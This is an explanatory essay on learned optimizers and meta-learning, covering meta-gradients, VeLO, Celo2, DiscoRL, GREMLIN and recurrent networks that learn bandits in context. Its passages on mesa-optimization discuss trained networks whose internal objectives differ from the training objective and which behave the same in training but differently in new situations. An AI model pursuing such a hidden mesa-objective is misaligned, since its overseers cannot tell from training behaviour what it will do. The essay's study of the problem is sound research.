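# Learned optimizers, meta-learning and the line between training processes and agents

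## The two-level picture of training and the argument against it

A learned optimizer is a rule for training neural networks that was itself produced by training. Engineers usually write such rules by hand. The wider field, in which one learning process produces or improves another, is called meta-learning. The usual account of machine learning has two levels: a simple training process that has no goals, and the trained system it produces, which may have goals. A learned optimizer belongs to both levels, since it is a product of training that also trains networks. This may erase the line between process and agent, or only show that people have drawn it in the wrong place, depending on what the line was supposed to separate.

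### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the network computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on a set of examples. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small.

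Trying every combination is hopeless even for tiny models. DS100's *Numerical Optimization*, a textbook chapter, gives the arithmetic for a model with only four features: a grid of 100 candidate values for each makes $100^4$, or 100 million, combinations, and every one of them requires a fresh calculation of the average loss. Gradient descent avoids the enumeration by using the slope of the loss. At the current parameters $\theta$ it computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which points in the direction of steepest increase, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

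$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It finds the square root of two by minimizing the loss $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2 = 2$, starting from a guess of 1.0. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. After about 400 more steps, the guess is within a thousandth of the right answer. Training a large network uses the same procedure but adjusts billions of numbers instead of one.

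The update rule is the formula that turns gradients into parameter changes. The one above is the simplest. Adam, a popular hand-written alternative, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each parameter its own step size.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, nobody supplies the right answers. The trained system is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. The environment returns a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward it collects. Textbooks routinely call the learner an "agent", but the term doesn't establish whether it has goals. In a comment under *Reward is the optimization target*, one contributor said they planned to argue against using the word for policy networks. An agent, in the narrower sense more useful here, is a system that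 acts as it does because of what its actions would bring about. A chess program that moves its knight because it calculates that the move leads to mate is an agent in this sense, but a table of memorized openings is not, even when it produces the same move.

### Optimizers, base and mesa

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied most of the vocabulary for the two levels. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies or the like) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent on a loss qualifies, with parameter settings as the options, and so does a planning program. An image classifier generally does not, because its low error comes from training and it does no search when it labels a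 photograph.

This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, regardless of how the system behaves. The standard example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does not search for anything. The person who designed it searched over possible tools, and the cap was the result.

Daniel Filan had used the bottle cap example earlier, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and credited it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system did not exist. Filan admits that the cap is not a very compelling counterexample, because some definitions already exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. A liver is harder to dismiss because it is complicated. Without it, its owner would die and earn nothing, yet it would be strange to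 call the liver an optimizer of its owner's bank balance. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply by reading a program's source code before running it, but had none to offer, and still knew of no adequate one when reviewing the post later.

Hubinger gave a further reason for looking at internals in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Two networks, one that searches and one that follows a bundle of heuristics, can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation, so observing them in training would not reveal which is which. This is a good argument for caring about mechanism, but it does not show that search is the right mechanism to care about. Hubinger and colleagues grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objects that their definition leaves out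 systems such as thermostats, which steer toward a result without comparing options.

When training produces a network that itself runs a search, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects among possible systems is the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected total reward. The network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training and which drives the network's behavior once training ends. The two objectives can agree on every training example and still differ, as when a network trained on mazes with only red doors learns to seek red things rather than doors. Making them agree is the problem of inner alignment.

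Many trained systems have no mesa-objective. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics. Gradient descent had selected those heuristics for winning, which would explain why the system looked as if it was trying to win, even if it did no search internally.

Why would training ever produce a searcher, then? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the space of candidates. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$, and the base optimizer has to spread the remainder across all $N$ varieties. The total applied to each variety is

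$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

This grows with $x$ as long as one more bit of inner search takes fewer than $N$ bits of optimization from the base optimizer. That condition may never hold in a uniform environment, but it is easy to meet in a very diverse one, because the network can direct all of its search at the current case, while the base optimizer has to prepare for every case in advance. The model assumes that the optimization needed to build a searcher does not depend on $N$, and it is presented with only modest claims, but it shows why a process that isn't aimed at producing goal-directed systems might produce them anyway.

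### One level up

Hubinger and colleagues place a meta-optimizer above the base optimizer. Its task is to produce a good base optimizer, for example by tuning the settings of gradient descent. They accept that what such a process finds is "a kind of learned optimizer", but set it aside as a separate subject. In meta-optimization, optimizing is the assigned job, whereas a mesa-optimizer searches because searching happened to help with some other job, so programmers can end up with one without having asked for it. This division is sensible for a paper about unintended goals, but it means that the standard treatment of the two levels covers rather little of meta-optimization, the case that causes the most trouble for them.

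The paper contains a hint of that trouble. Hubinger and colleagues discuss Comprehensive AI Services, a model of AI development in which services build further services in a long chain. They point out that a service in the middle could be a meta-optimizer with respect to the service below it and a mesa-optimizer with respect to the one above. "Base", "meta" and "mesa" are therefore relative terms, like "parent" and "child", and several of them can apply to the same system.

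However, nested planning does not always add a level. On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Hubinger whether a person who plans the year, decides to play Go and then plans moves is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the same mental machinery probably does both kinds of planning. A new level would require an internal search that selects one way of optimizing from among several.

Hubinger and colleagues generally treat the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, "and not as an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent", though they add that some of their considerations would apply to such an agent too. They make this modeling choice in passing, to prevent a misunderstanding of the word "mesa-optimizer", and don't argue that a base optimizer could not be an agent. They don't need to, because the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective arises from the fact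 that training selects systems by their outputs, and an intelligent agent that selected systems the same way would face the same gap.

### The argument

People often confuse two distinctions. The one between base and learned concerns which thing produced which, while the one between non-agent and agent concerns how a thing comes to act as it does. The two-level picture treats the two distinctions as matching, with non-agents doing the training and sometimes producing agents. They do match in the most familiar cases, but an image classifier is learned and isn't an agent. A person who designs a bottle cap is also a counterexample, because they are clearly an agent and have roughly the same relation to the cap as a base optimizer has to a network.

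People usually connect the two contrasts by arguing that gradient descent is only an update rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, with no agent involved. Learned optimizers challenge that argument.

1. The base optimizer is not an agent, because it is a mere update rule.
2. A learned system can be an agent.
3. Some learned systems are update rules.
4. So being an update rule cannot mark the difference.

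Premise (3) is the safest. PyLO's *Background*, an introduction to learned optimizers, compares Adam's formula with a trained replacement. The replacement feeds the gradient, its running averages, the current parameter value and the time step into a small neural network, which outputs a direction and a magnitude. The replacement uses these to compute the change to the parameter. The network typically has two or three hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, and its developers trained it on thousands of optimization tasks. Because the learned optimizer takes Adam's place in the training program, it is an update rule if Adam is one.

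Premise (2) is modest, since it requires only that a learned system *can* be an agent. Leading chess and Go programs already choose moves by computing where they lead and evaluating positions with learned judgments. Engineers hand-coded the search in those programs, but other networks have apparently learned to learn. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each claimed that a network trained with reinforcement learning was running a learning procedure of its own. Hubinger and colleagues cite both projects, and in 2019 they thought this work came closest to producing real mesa-optimizers.

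The argument's weak point is the step to its conclusion, (4). If "the difference" in (4) means the difference between base and learned, then (3) is enough to establish (4), given that the base optimizer is also an update rule. If it means the difference between non-agents and agents, (2) and (3) do not establish (4), because the learned agents and the learned update rules might be separate systems. Some mammals fly and some mammals are whales, but it does not follow that any whale flies. A defender of the two-level picture can therefore reply that the small network in PyLO's example is no more an agent than Adam is, and that being an update rule rules out agency however the rule was produced.

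That reply is fair, but it gives up the idea that the line between process and agent runs between the two levels, since it classes a learned system as a process for the same reason as gradient descent. It would also fail outright if one system were both an update rule and an agent. The obvious candidate is an inner learner that also chooses actions. An inner learner is a trained network that keeps learning in its activations or memory while its weights stay fixed.

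Much of the dispute is about which reason premise (1) should give for saying that the base optimizer is not an agent. One proposed reason is that agents search internally and the base optimizer does not. That is wrong if the 2019 definition is right, since gradient descent on a loss is one of that definition's leading examples of search. A second possible reason is that training changes a system slowly, while an agent responds to events as they happen. A third is that agents are the things a process selects among, while the process does the selecting. Either of these two would keep the conclusion in (1) and change only the explanation. But premise (3) raises a difficulty for the selection criterion, because a learned update rule is selected by one process and also helps determine which network another process produces. A fourth possible reason is that an agent adjusts to what it meets, while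 a rule stays the same. This also bears on (3), since an inner learner adjusts a great deal without any change to its weights.

A separate question for premise (2) is whether training a system on an objective makes it pursue that objective. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning shapes the computations inside a network but mostly does not become the network's goal. If Turner is right, a learned system could still be an agent, but the fact that it was trained on a reward would be poor evidence of what its goal was, or that it had one.

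## Update rules that are themselves trained

Training an update rule takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule trains a network for a number of steps, as Adam would. In the outer loop, a slower process adjusts the rule's own parameters based on how that training went, and the inner loop then starts again, usually on a new network. Researchers call the outer loop meta-training. When it ends, they freeze the rule and use it to train networks that were not part of meta-training.

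### The meta-gradient

Lifshitz, Zuler and colleagues (2026), in *L-SR1*, a paper on one such optimizer, give a general form for the inner step. Slightly simplified, it is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \varphi_\Theta\big(\nabla f(x_k),\, s_k\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the list of the network's parameters after $k$ steps, $f$ is the loss, and $s_k$ is whatever else the rule takes as input, such as running averages of past gradients. The function $\varphi$ is generally a small neural network, and $\Theta$ is the list of its own parameters. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case in which $\varphi$ multiplies the gradient by $-\eta$, so $\Theta$ contains a single number.

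Applying the rule $K$ times produces a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_K$, known as an unroll. The meta-loss scores the whole sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f(x_k)$$

The designer chooses the weights $w_k$. Equal weights favor rules that make progress early, while putting all the weight on step $K$ means that only the end of the run counts. This weighted sum is the meta-objective to be minimized.

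The meta-gradient is the slope of the meta-loss with respect to $\Theta$. Since $\Theta$ does not appear in $f$, it can affect the meta-loss only by changing where the network's parameters end up, and the chain rule keeps track of that:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla f(x_k)^\top \frac{dx_k}{d\Theta}$$

$$\frac{dx_{k+1}}{d\Theta} = \frac{dx_k}{d\Theta} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial \Theta} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial g} H_k \frac{dx_k}{d\Theta} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial s}\frac{ds_k}{d\Theta}$$

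The second line combines the effects of a small change in $\Theta$. The first term is the change it has already made to the network's parameters by step $k$, and the second is its direct effect on the rule's output. The change in parameters also alters the gradient $g$ that goes into the rule, which the third term accounts for using $H_k$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term covers the effect on the rule's memory. After computing the meta-gradient, a program takes a small step in $\Theta$ in the opposite direction. This is gradient descent again, applied to the rule instead of the network, usually with an ordinary hand-written optimizer.

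### A step size learned over too short a horizon

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of $K$. Take the loss $f = (10x^2 + y^2)/2$, which is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$, and start from the point (1, 1), where the loss is 5.5. The only learned quantity is the step size $\eta$, and the score is the loss at the last step. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$, so the meta-loss after $K$ steps is

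$$\mathcal{L}_K(\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(1-10\eta)^{2K} + (1-\eta)^{2K}\right]$$

Suppose meta-training uses the loss after only one step and begins with $\eta = 0.05$. The step reaches (0.5, 0.95), where the gradient is (5, 0.95). Raising $\eta$ would move that point by −10 in $x$ and −1 in $y$ per unit of $\eta$, so the meta-gradient is $5 \times (-10) + 0.95 \times (-1) = -50.95$. Because the meta-gradient is negative, the outer loop increases $\eta$ until the meta-gradient reaches zero, at about $\eta = 0.101$.

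| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.40 | 0.0071 |
| 0.173 | 3.04 | 0.00027 |
| 0.182 (2/11) | 3.68 | 0.0018 |

After one step, a step size of 0.182 looks bad because it overshoots the minimum in $x$ and lands at −0.82. But after 20 steps, its loss is about a quarter of that for 0.101. The smaller step size removes almost all of the error in $x$ at once and then reduces $y$ by only 10% per step, whereas 0.182 shrinks both coordinates by 18% per step, with $x$ changing sign each time. The best step size for a 20-step horizon is 0.173. At 0.101, where the one-step meta-gradient is zero, the 20-step meta-gradient is about −0.32 and would push the step size up.

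This example depends on the step size having to stay fixed for the whole run. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) note that on a quadratic loss without noise, looking one step ahead is optimal if the program can choose both the step size and the momentum (the share of the previous step to carry over) at every step. But real training uses sampled gradients, which are noisy. Small steps then lower the loss immediately by damping the random jitter along steep directions, but they hardly move the network along shallow ones. On standard benchmark datasets, Wu and colleagues found that meta-training with a horizon of 100 steps chose step sizes that were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

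An update rule meta-trained on short inner runs can do well on its meta-objective and badly at the job people built it for. Lengthening the runs is the obvious remedy, but each meta-gradient requires another run, and meta-training may need thousands of them. A step size tuned on short runs can show the same gap, and no one would call a step size an agent, so the gap alone is not a sign that the learned rule has goals of its own.

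### From small networks to language models

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, as the update rule. A network that handled tens of thousands of parameters jointly would have been enormous, so they applied the same small network to each parameter separately. At each step, the network takes the parameter's gradient and the memory from the previous step, and outputs the change to the parameter. All the copies share the same $\Theta$ but have separate memories, so they can treat parameters with different histories differently.

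They gave every step equal weight in the meta-loss, used unrolls of 20 steps, and adjusted $\Theta$ with Adam. To avoid computing second derivatives, they dropped the term containing $H_k$, as if changing the rule had no effect on later gradients. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the learned rule beat several hand-written optimizers with tuned learning rates. It still beat them when the network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. But the rule no longer worked when they changed the function that each unit applies to its input from a sigmoid to a ReLU. It had apparently learned how to train a certain family of networks, not how to optimize in general.

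Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to overcome this with scale. They meta-trained a rule on a very wide range of randomly generated tasks, including training other learned optimizers. This took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. For each block of weights in the target network, VeLO uses a recurrent network that takes in summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network, which computes the change to each parameter. Only the recurrent network's parameters are fixed after meta-training, so the tiny network's weights depend on the problem.

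Metz and colleagues scored VeLO on the final loss of complete runs, which deals with the short horizon directly but costs a great deal. Meta-gradients calculated by the chain rule also become unstable over long unrolls. They therefore used evolution strategies, a method that adds small random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ to $\Theta$, runs the inner loop with each of the $n$ perturbed rules, and weights each perturbation by the score $\mathcal{L}$ that it produced:

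$$\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\Theta + \epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations. This needs no derivatives of the inner loop, only the results of slightly different rules.

Because VeLO was scored only on the end of the run, its training loss can stall or even rise partway through, then drop sharply just before the scheduled finish. On 83 fairly small test tasks, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate every time, and more than four times faster on about half of them. It fell behind tuned optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On one reinforcement-learning task, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO independently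 and found that it was no faster than competing optimizers at reducing training loss. They also disputed the claim that it needs no tuning, since the user has to supply the total number of steps, and the right value depends on the problem.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO failed to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters, even though its meta-training used about ten times the compute that trained GPT-3. Their own rule, a network with two layers of eight units, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Its inputs for each parameter are the gradient, the parameter's value and several running averages, some taken over whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. It does not receive the fraction of training completed, and its output is rescaled to a standard size, so the user chooses the step size. Meta-training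 therefore does not determine the step size, which it gets wrong when its horizons are short.

Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Some of this performance comes from hand-written methods, though. Celo2 passes its output through a matrix operation taken from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer, and uses AdamW for certain parameters. When Moudgil and colleagues also added Muon's scaling factor to Celo2, the two methods nearly tied on a 124-million-parameter model, with final losses of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

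Later work has kept the compute for meta-training low while extending the runs on which such rules succeed. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that starting every inner run from a random network wastes effort, because meta-training keeps repeating the easy early steps, while the rule's small errors accumulate and do their damage later. Their method saves the network at the lowest loss it reached and often resumes from there. Because this made meta-training unstable, they also had the rule imitate a hand-written optimizer at first. After less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, the resulting version of Celo2 beat Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, though Muon still had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion.

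Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) restrict the rule further in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their rule stores averages of past gradients over separate time spans and outputs only a weight for each average. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on runs of 160 steps, yet the rule could train a small language model for 100,000 steps, ending with a loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Adam ran with its default settings and also trained the input and output layers of the model credited to the learned rule. Much of the reduction in meta-training compute since VeLO seems to have come from giving the rule less to learn.

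### Rules for reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer such as Celo2 is given a loss and computes updates to reduce it. Reinforcement learning provides only rewards, so a large part of the problem is working out what the network should move towards. Human-designed algorithms usually rely on a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation, and on bootstrapping, which uses the estimate for the next situation to improve the estimate for the current one.

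*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a trained update rule called Learned Policy Gradient, which has no built-in value function. Each learner that the rule trains (an "agent" in the textbook sense) outputs action probabilities and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. At every time step, the rule takes in the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor (which sets how much less later rewards count), the probability the learner gave to its chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states. The rule does not receive the observation or the identity of the action, so it can be applied unchanged to games with different screens and controls.

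The rule is a recurrent network that works backwards through a stretch of experience. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$, which determines how far to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action, and a target $\hat y$ for the prediction vector. The learner's parameters $\theta$ then change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

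The first term makes the action $a$ more likely in state $s$ when $\hat\pi$ is positive. The second moves the prediction towards its target, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are and $\alpha_y$ weights this term. The vector $y$ is useless at first and becomes useful only if the rule develops both a meaning for it and a way of using it to improve the policy, which made meta-training difficult and unstable.

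The outer loop runs many learners in parallel, each in its own environment and all using the same update rule. It changes the rule in the direction that would have increased the learners' returns after their updates. Computing this direction, called the meta-gradient, requires backpropagating through those updates, and memory limits allowed only a few at a time. After this training, the rule is fixed and new learners use it from scratch.

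Oh and colleagues meta-trained the rule only in toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. New learners trained with it then exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games. Across the Atari games overall, the rule still did worse than A2C, an established hand-written algorithm, but it beat A2C on most of the toy environments. A2C is a policy-gradient method, as was the hand-written outer loop that trained the rule, so on most of the toy environments the rule outperformed the type of algorithm that had produced it.

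Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, took the approach much further with DiscoRL. Their project page describes a "meta-network" that starts out random, so the update rule is random at first. A large population of learners uses it, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient comes from their performance. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, calls such a network a teacher. The teacher takes the learner's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the learner should move towards. In Gaspard's experiments, Adam then computes the parameter changes. Such a discovered rule therefore replaces the hand-written loss and can leave the hand-written optimizer in place, the reverse of what Celo2 does.

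DeepMind first produced the rule Disco57 from 57 Atari games, then Disco103 from 103 environments. New learners using the fixed rule did well in environments that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and DiscoRL matched or beat the leading methods on several benchmarks. The rule also improved as the number and variety of training environments increased. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

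Gaspard, an independent researcher, asked whether people need to design those environments. GREMLIN, released in November 2026, follows DiscoRL's procedure but replaces the human-made games with random neural networks. Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and episodes of 128 steps. One random network computes the next state from the current state and the action. Half of the reward depends on whether the learner chose the action that a second random network ranks highest. The other half is a third random network's score for the resulting state.

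Most random games are probably not worth learning, so Gaspard kept only those in which a standard learning algorithm clearly beat both repeating one action and cycling through a fixed pattern. Sixteen of the games that passed became the training set. Thirty-two learners trained at a time, each for 100,000 to a million steps before a new one replaced it. Meta-training took a total of 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours.

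Gaspard then froze the teacher and used it to train fresh learners on six human-designed tasks. The comparison includes the teacher with its random starting weights, the released Disco103 rule, and DQN, a hand-written algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five learners' scores after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better.

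| Task | Untrained teacher | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 ± 1 | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | −185 ± 11 | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 150 ± 6 | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 161 ± 10 | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 75 ± 3 | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

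GREMLIN beat the untrained teacher on all six tasks, so the random games must have supplied experience that was useful elsewhere. It lost to DQN on all six and to Disco103 on five. Individual learners also varied widely around the averages. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN learners scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained teacher. On four random games held back from meta-training, GREMLIN closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, so it transferred much better to games like those it was trained on.

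These results come from a single meta-training run, so they don't establish how reliably the method works. They are also not a fair test of DiscoRL, because DeepMind developed Disco103 with larger networks that learned from images over tens of millions of steps. Gaspard used small networks and short training, and for the Atari games used the contents of the console's memory as input instead of the screen.

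### What changes under a frozen rule

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) distinguishes a discovered rule's parameters from its internal state, which includes its memory and running averages. Freezing the rule fixes only the parameters. The internal state can still change, as can the policy, its store of past experience and the optimizer's statistics, so the same frozen rule can respond differently to the same reward early and late in training. This counts against using adaptation to tell agents from rules, but such changes are not unique to learned rules, since Adam's running averages also change while its formula stays fixed.

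A frozen rule can still be wrong for its setting. DeepMind discovered Disco103 in single-agent environments, and Luo and Li used it to train learners alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the pair's total return rose by 1.07, but the partner's improvement hid a decline in the learner. When Luo and Li paired the trained learner with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than at the start. They attribute such behavior partly to the rule not accounting for how one learner's update affects the other's next update. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook the hand-written method it was compared with.

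Researchers can also meta-train a rule for such settings from the start. DUOS, the system in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), plays repeated games against an opponent. After each match, its frozen meta-network takes in the game's payoffs and a record of the match, including both players' moves. It uses these to change the parameters of a second network, which sets the probability of each move in the next match.

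In DUOS, as in Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, one network does the updating and another chooses the actions. If the two networks count as separate systems, the first can be called the training process and the second the agent. To an opponent, however, DUOS is a single player that changes its strategy between matches.

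## Learning algorithms that run inside a trained network

A recurrent network can learn without changing any weights, because its memory changes at every step and its next action depends on that memory. With the right weights, it can improve at an unfamiliar task within a few dozen moves. Update rules such as Celo2 and Disco103, by contrast, change the weights of another network. Unlike DUOS, a recurrent network needs no second network to do the updating. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the process still has an inner and an outer learning stage. The inner stage happens entirely in the network's activations.

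### What a two-armed bandit demands of memory

The standard test is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. The player doesn't know the probabilities and wants the largest total from a limited number of pulls. Suppose that each arm's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses on an arm, Bayes' rule puts the chance that its next pull pays at

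$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Suppose the left arm has won on 6 of 10 pulls and the right arm is untried. The estimates are 0.583 and 0.5, so with one pull remaining the player should choose left. With two remaining, left is still the better start, for an expected total of 1.167 against 1.125. But with three remaining, trying the right arm first is very slightly better (1.764 against 1.761), because a win there would raise its estimate to 0.667 and leave two pulls to use it.

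The best player needs four counts, the wins and losses on each arm, and has to know how long the game lasts. The estimated win rates alone are not enough. Three wins in four pulls and one win in one pull both give an estimate of 0.667, but the second arm is less certain and so more worth testing. With two pulls left, starting with the second arm gives an expected 1.389 wins, against 1.365 for starting with the first. The order of the wins and losses doesn't matter, so the four counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything relevant.

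### How training produces an inner learner

At each step, the network combines its previous memory $h_{t-1}$ with its last action and the reward that followed, and then picks an action based on the new memory:

$$h_t = F_W(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_W(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The outer loop adjusts the weights $W$ to increase the expected total reward over an episode of $T$ pulls:

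$$J(W) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Each episode draws a new bandit $b$ from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and starts with blank memory. A network that ignores its rewards averages 50 wins in 100 pulls, however it plays, because neither arm is better on average. A player who knew the better arm from the start would average about 67. The network can improve on 50 only by letting past rewards influence later pulls. If a small change in $W$ makes a win on the left arm leave a trace in memory that makes another left pull more likely, $J$ goes up, and the outer loop keeps the change. Many such changes can turn the trace into something like a tally.

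After the outer loop stops, $F_W$ keeps updating the memory. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the resulting procedure imitates the Bayes-optimal policy if meta-training reaches its optimum. In practice, meta-training may stop well short of that optimum.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *RL²* on random bandits, with a hand-written reinforcement-learning algorithm as the outer loop. They compared the trained network with several hand-designed strategies. The ε-greedy strategy usually pulls the arm with the best record and occasionally pulls one at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the current estimates and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index is optimal when the bandit never ends and later rewards are discounted, though they had to approximate it. The table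 shows average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls and arms | Random | ε-greedy | Thompson | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 5 arms | 49.9 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 249.8 | 388.2 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 413.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network does best in short games, partly because the other methods were mostly designed for long ones. In the hardest setting it trails the Gittins index by about 25. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy's pulls, and it then matched that strategy's performance. The network could evidently represent a better learning procedure, but the outer loop had failed to find one.

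The same pattern appeared in random tasks with ten states and five actions, where actions also affect what happens next. Over 10 episodes the network scored 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method, but over 100 episodes it scored lower, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Each task has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in ten episodes, so stopping exploration early probably gives a higher score in the short runs, and the network could learn to do this.

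### Procedures fitted to their tasks

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, ran similar experiments at the same time. They trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on new bandits. On average, the five best of 100 training configurations did better than Thompson sampling and worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network performed at chance. The outer loop still received the rewards, so learning within an episode must depend on the reward input.

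The inner procedure also depended on the bandits used in training. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on linked arms, whose reward probabilities added up to 1, so a loss on one arm was evidence in favor of the other. On linked arms, these networks did about as well as the Gittins index and beat networks trained on independent arms. They did worse when the arms were independent.

Another experiment had eleven arms and five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random for each episode, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the amount indicated which arm paid 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.40 for any other arm, but the remaining four pulls can then earn 5 each, for an average total of 20.55. Searching through the first ten arms one by one would average 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh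 arm once and then pulled the arm that paid 5.

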